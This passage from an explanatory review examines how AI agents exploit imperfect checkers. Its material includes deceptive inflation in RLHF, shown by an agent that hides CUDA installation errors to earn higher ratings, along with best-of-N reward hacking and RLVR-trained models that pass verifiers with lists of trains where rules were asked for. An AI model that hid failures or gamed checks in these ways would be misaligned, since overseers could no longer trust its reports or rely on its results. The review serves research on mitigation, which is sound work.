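More tries raise the chance that some action passes, but not the chance that a passing action is good. If each try has a 1 percent chance of producing a good action, and the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad ones, ten tries give about a 9 percent chance of a good result. That is close to the 10 percent that a perfect checker would give. A thousand tries give about 50 percent, while a perfect checker would make success almost certain. If the agent can't produce a good action at all, a bad one still passes within 100 tries 63 percent of the time.

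Retrying is worse when the agent doesn't know how hard its task is, a case that *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) analyzes. Suppose 50 percent of proposals are good on half of all tasks, the easy ones, and 0.1 percent are good on the other half, the hard ones. If the first proposal passes, it is bad about 3 percent of the time. But ten rejections in a row are strong evidence that the task is hard, so if the eleventh proposal passes, it is bad about 87 percent of the time. An agent that falls back on a safe default after a few rejections would avoid most of these errors.

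Checking the same proposal twice may not help, because the checker can miss the same hidden flaw both times. An inspector who can't see inside a pump's casing will approve a pump with a crack inside its casing every time. A second check would cut the share of bad proposals that pass from 1 percent to 0.01 percent only if the checker's mistakes were independent.

These calculations treat f as fixed. An agent that learns what the checker can't see can propose more of the bad actions that pass, which raises f.

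### When the evaluator sees only the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of the agent's attempts, a program learns from their choices to rate attempts, and training pushes the agent toward the highest rating. In the paper's model, the agent sees everything that happens, but the evaluator sees only part of it and guesses the rest. An attempt's rating is the total value the evaluator expects it to have, given what they saw.

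The overestimation error is the amount by which the rating exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the rating falls short, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging these errors over everything a policy might do gives two ways in which one policy can compare badly with another:

- **Deceptive inflation:** evaluators overestimate the policy more, and its rating is higher.
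- **Overjustification:** evaluators underestimate the policy less, but its true value is lower.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning next steps. Explaining the work for the whole hour would give the advisor a more accurate picture of it but leave no time to plan.

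Their theorem concerns cases where the highest-rated policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest rating. Compared with the truly best policy, the highest-rated one must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

rating − true value = overestimation − underestimation.

A policy's rating minus its true value equals its overestimation minus its underestimation. The highest-rated policy has a higher rating and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with a higher rating is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true value is called overjustification, so the highest-rated policy must show at least one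 of them.

The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that the program has enough comparisons to learn the ratings exactly. The proof essentially just tracks quantities, so "deceptive" here doesn't imply that the agent intends to mislead anyone.

In the paper's main example, an agent has 1 point for installing the drivers for a graphics card. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package that lets other programs use the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the installation, but hiding a failure this way subtracts 1 more point. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped or hid a failure.

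The table shows two versions. In the first, the installation works half the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log is 50 percent likely to hide a failure. In the second, the installation works 10 percent of the time, and the evaluator thinks a silent log is 90 percent likely to hide a failure.

| What the agent does | True value, 50% success | Rating, 50% success | True value, 10% success | Rating, 10% success |
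|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success is 50 percent likely, hiding errors gets the highest rating, although installing without hiding them is better. This is deceptive inflation, and the hiding would continue until the evaluator was more than five-sixths sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

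When success is only 10 percent likely, the agent should stop. But the evaluator is so suspicious of an empty log that stopping gets the lowest rating. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure is rated higher. This is overjustification, so making evaluators more suspicious can replace one problem with the other.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves would give correct ratings on average. If the agent always hid its errors, this evaluator would know that a silent log meant a failure. Lang and colleagues think such knowledge is unrealistic, so they also tried giving the training program information about what the evaluator sees and believes. In four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, this method found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

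In the remaining case, the agent succeeded 50 percent of the time and still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings can't show whether people value the two kinds of success equally.

### Settling for a good rating

Lang and colleagues prove a lemma that applies to any two policies, so one of them can be a satisficer's. If the satisficer's policy has a higher rating but a lower true value than some alternative, it must show deceptive inflation or overjustification compared with that alternative. But a satisficer doesn't have to choose such a policy.

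Suppose success is 50 percent likely and the agent needs a rating of at least 3. Installing openly and hiding errors both pass, so an agent that picks at random between them is honest half the time, while a maximizer never is. With a threshold of 4, only hiding errors passes. When success is 10 percent likely, no threshold favors stopping, because any threshold low enough for stopping to pass also admits the two worse options. From the identity above,

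true value ≥ threshold − average overestimation,

so a threshold on ratings guarantees little unless something else limits how much evaluators overestimate.

The result also depends on whether the threshold applies to the policy's average rating or to each log. Suppose the evaluator is only 10 percent suspicious, so a silent log gets a rating of 0.4. If each log has to reach 0, hiding errors always passes, but installing openly passes only when the installation works. If each log has to reach 5, a silent log fails, and hiding errors has no advantage.

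Settling can help most when the best action sometimes looks bad. In an example adapted from Lang and colleagues, a mechanic can leave a cracked pump alone, paint over the crack or weld it. Welding works 95 percent of the time, and when it fails, the crack stays visible. A painted pump and a successfully welded one look the same, so they get the same rating. No set of ratings would make a maximizer weld. It paints if that rating is higher than a visibly cracked pump's, because paint always hides the crack, and leaves the pump alone if the rating is lower.

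A satisficer that needs at least a 90 percent chance of a sound-looking pump could either weld or paint. A quantilizer would do better if its trusted distribution came from mechanics who weld 98 percent of the time and paint the other 2 percent. With a q of 0.5, it would paint only 4 percent of the time. The protection comes from the mechanics' habits, since the ratings don't favor welding over painting.

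### What verdicts can't reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a checker's past verdicts alone aren't enough to find the wrong answers it has accepted. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on whether an automatic checker accepts its answers. Their proof assumes the checker accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. The training record contains every task, answer and verdict, along with the model's internal numbers at every step.

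For example, suppose a model writes programs that total a customer's invoices. Forty percent of its programs round each amount before adding, 30 percent round only the total, and the rest fail the tests. The test invoices are all in whole dollars, so both kinds of rounding pass. Which kind is correct depends on the customer's accounting rule, which isn't in the record. Moya and colleagues' three limits then work as follows:

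1. **Detection.** If the customer accepts either kind of rounding, there are no accepted errors. If the customer accepts only one, there are many. The record is the same in both cases, so a monitor that uses only the record raises the alarm equally often. If it detects real errors 90 percent of the time, it also raises a false alarm 90 percent of the time.
2. **Identification.** Suppose the monitor knows that the customer accepts only one kind. If it guesses that rounding each amount is wrong, it is right under one accounting rule and wrong under the other. For any accepted answer, its chance of being wrong is at least one half under one of the two rules.
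3. **Selective control.** A change in training that makes the model round each amount less often removes errors under one rule, but removes correct answers under the other. No method that uses only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct answers.

The records match because the check doesn't use the accounting rule. If training is run twice, once under each rule, with the same starting model and the same random draws, then in the first step the model gets the same task, writes the same program and receives the same verdict. The model therefore changes in the same way, and the next step is the same too. By induction, the two records are identical however long training lasts. A monitor or controller that uses only the record must behave the same way in both runs, so more verdicts from the same check don't help it tell the rules apart. The mirror-image argument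 in the corrupt-reward model has the same structure.

The limits rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible standard of correctness, but a monitor can still succeed by using knowledge from outside the record. For example, a person who knows the accounting rule can pick out the wrong programs by reading them.

The third limit also applies to a common safeguard, a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Moya and colleagues show that if K is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, then

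change in the probability of an accepted error ≤ √(K/2).

If K is 0.02, the probability of an accepted error can change by at most 10 percentage points. If the reference model makes accepted errors 5 percent of the time, the trained model can make them at most 15 percent of the time. But if the reference model makes them 30 percent of the time, the trained model must make them at least 20 percent of the time. Like a quantilizer's 1/q bound, this guarantee depends on how good the starting behavior is.

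### Auditing some accepted answers

An audit supplies the missing information about whether an accepted answer is correct. Even a simple random audit helps detect errors. If 300 randomly chosen accepted answers are all correct, the error rate among accepted answers is probably below 1 percent, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no errors less than 5 percent of the time.

Moya and colleagues also use audits to change what the model learns. The obvious correction makes the errors that the auditor found less likely. But the same parameters produce right and wrong answers, so the correction can suppress both. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Since

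probability of acceptance = probability of a correct answer + probability of an accepted error,

whatever the correction takes away from accepted errors then goes to correct answers.

Correcting the check's rewards with audits provably reduces accepted errors and increases correct answers if the audits cover every accepted error the model makes and the correction is stronger than the rewards' push toward errors. Partial coverage can be enough if the errors the auditor misses are similar to the ones it finds. Auditing a random quarter of accepted answers and counting each error found four times also gives the right correction on average, though any single estimate may be noisy. This fails if some kinds of answers have no chance of being audited.

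The method was tested on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given rule, but the check covered only the last pair. Each task included a hint with a correct last pair and a mistake in the earlier digits, so copying the hint passed the check. The model had already learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. The table shows average results on test tasks over five runs, each with 320 training answers.

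| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| On verdicts alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With half audited | 99.1% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| With a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them. The obvious correction, without the adjustment for acceptance, worked about as well in the end, reaching 98.4 percent correct with full auditing. The adjustment mainly made learning faster. After five of the twenty rounds, the adjusted version got 85.0 percent of a separate set of tasks right, while the obvious correction got 65.6 percent.

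Auditing was easy in the experiment because a computer could determine the correct answer at once, and the errors were common and mostly of one kind. If only one accepted answer in a thousand were wrong, 72 random audits would have a 7 percent chance of finding any errors. For the water-pipe plan, an audit might require a laboratory test or twenty years of waiting. An auditor with only the checker's information would repeat the checker's mistakes.

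### Judging a state from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues propose a different way to add information to their corrupt-reward model, in which an agent can normally observe a state's reward only while in that state. With decoupled feedback, as they call it, the agent can receive an evaluation of one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen might receive a supervisor's careful assessment of standing in the shower. Agents that learn from stories, or from watching an expert's choices, also get information about states they aren't in.

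Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and a corrupt state can distort any evaluation the agent receives there. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every state's true reward in a finite expected time if it can move between all the states and can observe each state's reward from either

- at least one state that the designers know to be safe, such as the laboratory where they built the agent, or
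- more than 2q different states.

The second condition works by majority vote. In the earlier example, at most two of the ten rooms were corrupt, and an agent that aimed at true reward could still lose 0.9 per step indefinitely. Suppose the agent can observe each room's reward from five different rooms. At least three of the five readings are accurate, and accurate readings agree, so the majority is right. The agent can learn the true rewards and go to the best room, and its average regret per step falls toward zero. It no longer has to choose at random to protect itself from false readings.

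The result assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on which state it is judging. This is plausible for a faulty sensor, but less so for people who share a blind spot. If five evaluators each err independently 10 percent of the time, their majority is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But if all five read the same CUDA log and make the same assumption about silence, their majority is wrong as often as any one of them.

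A single person who tries to run a program that needs CUDA would be more useful than all five. That person serves as the safe state, as long as the agent can't interfere with the test. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human misjudgments probably need different assumptions from faulty sensors. For those cases, they point back to quantilizing, which doesn't depend on the source of the error.

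## Do experiments show that less selection means less gaming?

An agent can also limit the damage from a checker's errors by searching less. Most tests of this idea use best-of-N, which generates N answers with a language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest.

On average, the answer returned by best-of-N outscores N/(N + 1) of the answers the model might write, which is 50 percent when N is 1, 90 percent when N is 9, and 99 percent when N is 99. Errors that affect only extreme scores therefore stay rare in returned answers until N is large. If one answer in a thousand has a flaw that always earns it the top score, the chance of returning a flawed answer is about 1 percent for best-of-10, 10 percent for best-of-100, and 63 percent for best-of-1,000.

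### Quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as selection gets stricter. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then used the smaller models' scores to select answers. As selection got stricter, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the larger model's scores rose and then fell.

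Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, so some of the errors must have had heavier tails or favored worse answers.

Gao and colleagues measured selection by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N, they calculated it as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.4 when N is 10 and 5.9 when N is 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true quality was close to

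gain = d × (a − b × d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. They chose the formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The gain peaks when d is a/(2b) and disappears when d reaches a/b, at four times the peak's divergence. For example, if quality peaks at N = 16, best-of-4,200 is no better than a single answer. For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d × (a − b ln d), so the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Reinforcement learning also needed much more divergence to get the same improvement, so a divergence limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other.

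Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true quality. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that research on over-optimization often takes the reward model as given, without examining how much divergence its training data can support.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning. The penalty had about the same effect on true quality as stopping early, but they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

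### Finding the peak

Suppose an answer's true value equals the share of answers it outscores, except that answers in the top 5 percent by score are worth 0. The expected true value of best-of-N is then

N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N + 1).

This is 0.45 for a single answer, 0.62 for best-of-4 and 0.07 for best-of-50. From N = 14 onward, best-of-N is worse than taking the first answer.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a theorem about such curves. As selection gets stricter, true value changes direction at most once, which leaves four cases:

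- It keeps rising.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking. The turning point is the hacking threshold.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It falls from the start.

The theorem is stated for any true reward that is bounded and never negative, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.05 for best-of-50 and 0.63 for best-of-1,000, so it rises, falls and then rises again as N grows. For best-of-N, the theorem holds if true value changes direction at most once as proxy score increases. Unless designers know that this condition is met, they can't be sure that a peak they find is the only one.

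Khalaf and colleagues use an algorithm called HedgeTune to find the hacking threshold. The algorithm takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and calculates where further selection stops helping. In the example with the faulty top 5 percent, the threshold is 3.94, which rounds to best-of-4.

They also tuned a softer rule that draws N answers and picks one at random, favoring higher scores. They tested it on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, altering the proxy so that higher scores meant lower true reward among the top 5 percent. From about N = 50, the tuned rule earned around 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. In other experiments, some trained reward models conflicted with true reward throughout, and the best setting in those cases was no selection.

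A satisficer can do better than best-of-N with the same faulty scores. In the example, a satisficer that takes the first answer above the 70th percentile averages 0.69 and needs about 3.3 draws. Best-of-4 averages 0.62 because it picks the highest-scoring answer it draws, and the worthless answers are among the highest scores. A satisficer still needs a well-chosen threshold, since one that accepts only answers above the 95th percentile gets 0.

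### A robot with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N on a simulated robot arm. A model takes images and instructions and proposes N short sequences of movements. A checker simulates the next five control steps of each sequence and scores its safety and progress. The robot follows the best-scoring sequence for five steps, then the process repeats.

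The researchers gave the checker one of three faults: errors of about 10 centimeters in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responds too weakly, or an arm that responds too strongly. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking a safety rule.

| Tasks and checker | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, faulty checkers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
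| All 60 cases, perfect checker | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Hardest human-interaction tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |

Over all 60 cases, more selection helped slightly, even with a faulty checker. Khattar and colleagues chose the last two rows because those rows show large declines. The fall from 82 to 70 percent is a drop from 41 to 35 safe completions out of 50 episodes, which could be chance. The soda task had only ten episodes for each value of N.

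The researchers' count of unsafe choices is stronger evidence. They took saved decisions and applied a rule that discards every action the checker predicts to be unsafe, then chooses the remaining action with the most progress. With position errors, this rule chose an unsafe action 95 times when it had 5 candidates and 161 times when it had 75. Each time, the checker predicted no violation but the action caused one, which the researchers call a missed unsafe choice.

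The rule still maximizes progress among the actions that pass its safety threshold. A robot that picked at random among those actions would choose unsafe ones about equally often at any N, because the extra candidates come from the same mix.

Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing at random from all 75 candidates, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. With the best setting for each fault, safe completion rose from 48.7 to 53.0 percent when the simulated arm was too weak and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent when it was too strong. With position errors, the gain was about one percentage point. Most of the benefit disappeared when higher scores were favored only very slightly, and no single setting was best for every fault.

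The 53.0 percent is higher than the 49.8 percent for strict selection with a perfect checker. The difference could be chance, but it might also be real, because even the perfect checker looks only five steps ahead, so its score is a proxy for finishing the task safely.

### Distrusting unusual answers

Another approach, called pessimism, keeps N large but lowers the scores that are most likely to be wrong. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models conservatively instead of relying on one. This improved best-of-N by up to 70 percent and practically eliminated over-optimization, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. The method helps less when all the reward models make the same mistake.

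Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and penalize answers that look unusual to it. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it learned from, so its error serves as a warning:

cautious score = reward − λ × prediction error.

A higher λ means more caution. They trained the network on a language model's own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, without labels for which answers were correct. They then tested selection on GSM8K and two other problem sets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

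| Problems | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With caution, N = 512 | Caution alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, a program that used the reward model alone would do better to stop at its best N than to continue to 512. A program that also used caution could continue to 512 and do better than the reward model alone at either N.

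"Caution alone" ignores the reward and picks the answer with the smallest prediction error. On the two less familiar sets, this was more accurate than using the reward model, with or without caution. The reward model apparently did more harm than good there at large N. Like a quantilizer, the method protects against gaming by staying close to ordinary behavior, which in this case was the model's own.

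### When wrong answers have the highest scores

Reward models can score correct answers higher on average and still give their highest scores to wrong ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-N as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

Suppose both groups' scores follow normal distributions. If correct answers have a higher mean but wrong answers have a larger spread, accuracy first rises with N and then falls toward zero. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

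N = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

For example, suppose correct answers' scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, they catch up at about N = 3,000. If it is 2, they catch up at about N = 7. Two reward models that score correct answers higher by the same average margin can therefore have very different safe limits on N.

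Yano and colleagues found that real reward models gave correct answers higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Heavy-tailed scores aren't always a problem, because best-of-N can keep improving if the extreme scores belong mostly to correct answers.

The stopping rule uses only the scores. After at least 32 answers, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to them and treats the group with the higher mean as correct. It stops if the other group has a larger spread and sampling has passed the formula's limit. With a reward model that was especially prone to over-optimization, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N on the datasets where accuracy declined with more answers, and it needed far fewer answers. It didn't raise accuracy on datasets where more answers kept helping.

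The rule can be applied without knowing the correct answers, but applying it doesn't test its assumption about which group is correct. If the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average, this can't be detected from the scores alone.

### Training toward a set point

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so a threshold can set the point at which training stops pushing a reward higher. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024). They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent. They used an average of other text measures as a stand-in for true quality.

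True quality rose and then fell as training pushed up either reward. The researchers estimated the pair of reward levels at which quality peaked and used them as thresholds. They compared ordinary training with four designs:

1. Hit both thresholds, with no other goal.
2. Keep both rewards at or above their thresholds while staying as close as possible to the original model.
3. Keep both rewards exactly at their thresholds while staying as close as possible to the original model.
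4. Maximize both rewards without exceeding the thresholds.

The third design finished with the highest quality, slightly ahead of the second, and both did better than ordinary training and the other two designs. The second may have finished behind the third because its intent reward kept rising past its threshold. The first design tests settling most directly, so its weaker result suggests that thresholds work better when the agent also has a reason to stay near its original behavior.

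With the third design, lowering the thresholds by 10 percent made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner. Raising them by 10 percent pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, which lowered quality.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested constrained training on a model with 7 billion parameters. The training held the proxy reward near its threshold, as intended, but the true reward, as judged by a larger model, kept changing. This can happen because many different policies can have the same proxy reward. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to show where over-optimization begins.

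The paper's own method performed best of those compared. It lets the model maximize reward but heavily penalizes words that the reward model's training data would not have contained in that context. The reward model agreed with the larger model on 76 percent of comparisons when answers avoided such words, but on only 58 percent when they didn't. Knowing where a score is reliable may therefore help more than capping it.

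Designers can also apply a threshold without retraining the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes SITAlign, which adjusts a model's choice of words as it writes. It maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to reach a set level on average. On one dataset, its win-or-tie rate for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, was 22.3 percent higher than that of a leading method that balances several scores.

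To justify the threshold, the researchers grouped sample responses by harmlessness score, which ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. But a system that maximizes helpfulness among the responses that pass could favor the harmful ones, just as the robot chose more unsafe actions under its safety rule when it had more candidates.

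### What does stopping early cost?

Setting a good stopping point requires evidence about true quality besides the score. HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers, Moskovitz and colleagues needed repeated evaluations during training, and the SITAlign threshold relied on GPT-4's judgments. This can still be practical, because a few thousand evaluations of true quality could set the limit for millions of decisions that use only the score. It isn't possible if nobody can measure true quality, and the limit may become wrong when the tasks change.

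In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) reports that a change to a model's instructions raised the share of its explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Wahi also notes that an imperfect score doesn't necessarily cause quality to decline. If every answer's score is too high by the same amount, the answers are still ranked correctly, and stopping early only loses quality.

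Lost performance is the main objection to limiting optimization. Shah and colleagues expect conservative optimization to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts an agent's planning and actions everywhere, including where the reward is accurate. They therefore doubt that its benefits will justify the loss, though they call for more experiments on the tradeoff.

In the best-of-N experiments, whether selecting less hurts performance depends on which side of the peak the agent is on. On GSM8K, stopping at the best N instead of continuing to 512 would have raised accuracy by almost eight points and saved computation. For the robot with faulty checkers, going from 75 candidates back to one would have lowered safe completion by about three points. A designer who can locate the peak may lose nothing by stopping there, but one who has to guess may stop much too early. Most of these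 experiments used small models and weak reward models, and a better reward model could move the peak to a much larger N.

Stopping at the peak also doesn't fix the score's faults. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes this point about weaker optimization in general. On BigBench-Hard, selecting with the reward model gave only 17.3 percent accuracy even at the best N, while caution alone gave 22.1 percent at N = 512.

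Gaming also begins before average quality peaks. In the example with the faulty top 5 percent, best-of-4 has the highest average value but returns a worthless answer 18.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a single answer. Selecting less always reduces gaming in this example, but going below N = 4 also lowers average quality. If each worthless answer were worth −5 instead of 0, it would be best to take a single answer without selection. Designers who fear rare but serious harm therefore have to stop well before average quality peaks on ordinary tasks, which lowers performance on those tasks.

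## Does training a model to pass checks produce an agent that settles?

Those experiments used graded scores, so the agent could always try for a higher one. In RLVR, an automatic checker simply passes or fails each of the model's answers, which looks like a way to produce a satisficer. A program that barely passes its tests earns the same reward as an elegant one, so the model gains nothing by polishing an answer that already passes.

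But training changes the model rather than any single answer, and it raises the probability that the model's answers pass. As Moya and colleagues write it, the objective is

J = P(the checker accepts the model's answer), averaged over tasks.

The enchanted broom's utility was also either 1 or 0. Suppose a model has two ways to handle a coding task. It can write an honest solution, which passes 90 percent of the time, or recognize the test inputs and return the expected outputs, which passes 99.9 percent of the time. A satisficer that needs a 90 percent chance of passing could use either. Training favors the second because it passes more often.

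This pressure eventually fades. GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer passes, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that group, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. With eight answers per group, all eight pass 43 percent of the time with the honest method and 99 percent with the other one. The model therefore settles only once it passes almost every time, and it settles on whichever method got it there.

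### In theory, a quantilizer

Designers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and theory then predicts something safer. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about the best tradeoff between reward and drift. The resulting policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the original model) × e^(reward/β),

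where β is the strength of the penalty. All accepted answers to a task have the same reward, so their probabilities all grow by the same factor. If the original model gives a correct answer 20 percent of the time and an accepted error 5 percent of the time, one accepted answer in five is an error. That share stays the same after training, however weak the penalty.

As β approaches zero, the model produces only answers that pass, in their original proportions. It then behaves like a satisficer that draws answers from the original model until one passes. This satisficer is a quantilizer with q equal to the original pass rate, here 0.25. Accepted errors become four times (1/q) as likely, rising from 5 to 20 percent.

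Real training differs from this ideal. It takes many small steps, often with little or no penalty, and each step changes parameters that the model also uses for other answers and tasks.

### When accepted errors take over

Moya and colleagues work out when such training makes the model worse. They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient of J in tiny steps. Let p be the probability that an answer passes and h the share of passing answers that are errors. The probability of a correct answer is then p(1 − h), and it changes at the rate

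(1 − h) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of h).

The first term is what the model gains by passing more often, and the second is what it loses as errors make up more of its passing answers. When the second term is larger, reward rises while correctness falls. Suppose a model passes half the time and a fifth of its passing answers are wrong, so it is correct 40 percent of the time. If its pass rate rises to 60 percent but more than a third of its passing answers are now wrong, it is correct less often than before.

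A second result gives the condition for that share to grow. Let s_C be the direction in which a change to the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct answers, and define s_E for accepted errors and s_R for rejected answers in the same way. The share h grows exactly when

(s_E − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + h × |s_E − s_C|² > 0.

The first term is positive if changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones favor accepted errors even more. Learning the expected answer format could do this if it helps lazy answers pass more than it helps careful ones. The second term is never negative. It increases with h because errors that are already common contribute more to the reward, so accepted errors can reinforce their own growth.

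If learning one kind of answer has no effect on learning the other, and both are equally easy to learn, the condition reduces to h > 1/2, so the more common kind crowds out the other. If s_E is twice as long as s_C, so that errors respond more strongly to training, the threshold for h drops to 1/5.

In a simple simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness fell throughout training when h started at 0.5, rose and then fell when h started at 0.3, and kept rising when h started at 0.1. The condition describes a single moment, so growth can later stop or reverse. Their small language model first learned from examples with equal numbers of correct answers and accepted errors. After training on verdicts alone, it was almost never correct.

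### Lists in place of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in existing models. Each task describes some trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that separates the two groups. A good answer might be "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." Some models instead wrote that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on. A checker that tests only whether the answer labels these trains correctly will accept the list.

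Helff and colleagues tested for these lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A real rule still passes after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 fails. The table shows results for the 250 hardest of 1,000 tasks.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Passed only with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% |
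| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2% | 0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% |

Over all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium, and 84 at high. More effort also helped it find more real rules. But on the hardest tasks, shortcuts made up about 24 percent of its passing answers at medium effort and 35 percent at high. A user who saw only the pass rate would have overestimated the improvement.

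Some lists were harder to spot. GPT-5 wrote one as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has any of several cars, listed by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to hide their shortcuts. Or GPT-5 may have used that form simply because the task asked for a rule.

Models trained without RLVR produced no shortcuts. This comparison is only suggestive, because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. RLVR also doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Olmo 3, an open model trained with RLVR, produced none in either its 7-billion- or 32-billion-parameter version, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13.

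A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the checker. One checker tested the labels, and the other also renamed the trains. For the copy trained with the first checker, reward under both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward for correct labels kept climbing while the reward under renaming leveled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a scale of 10 by the end. With the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

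### Gaming outside the training tasks

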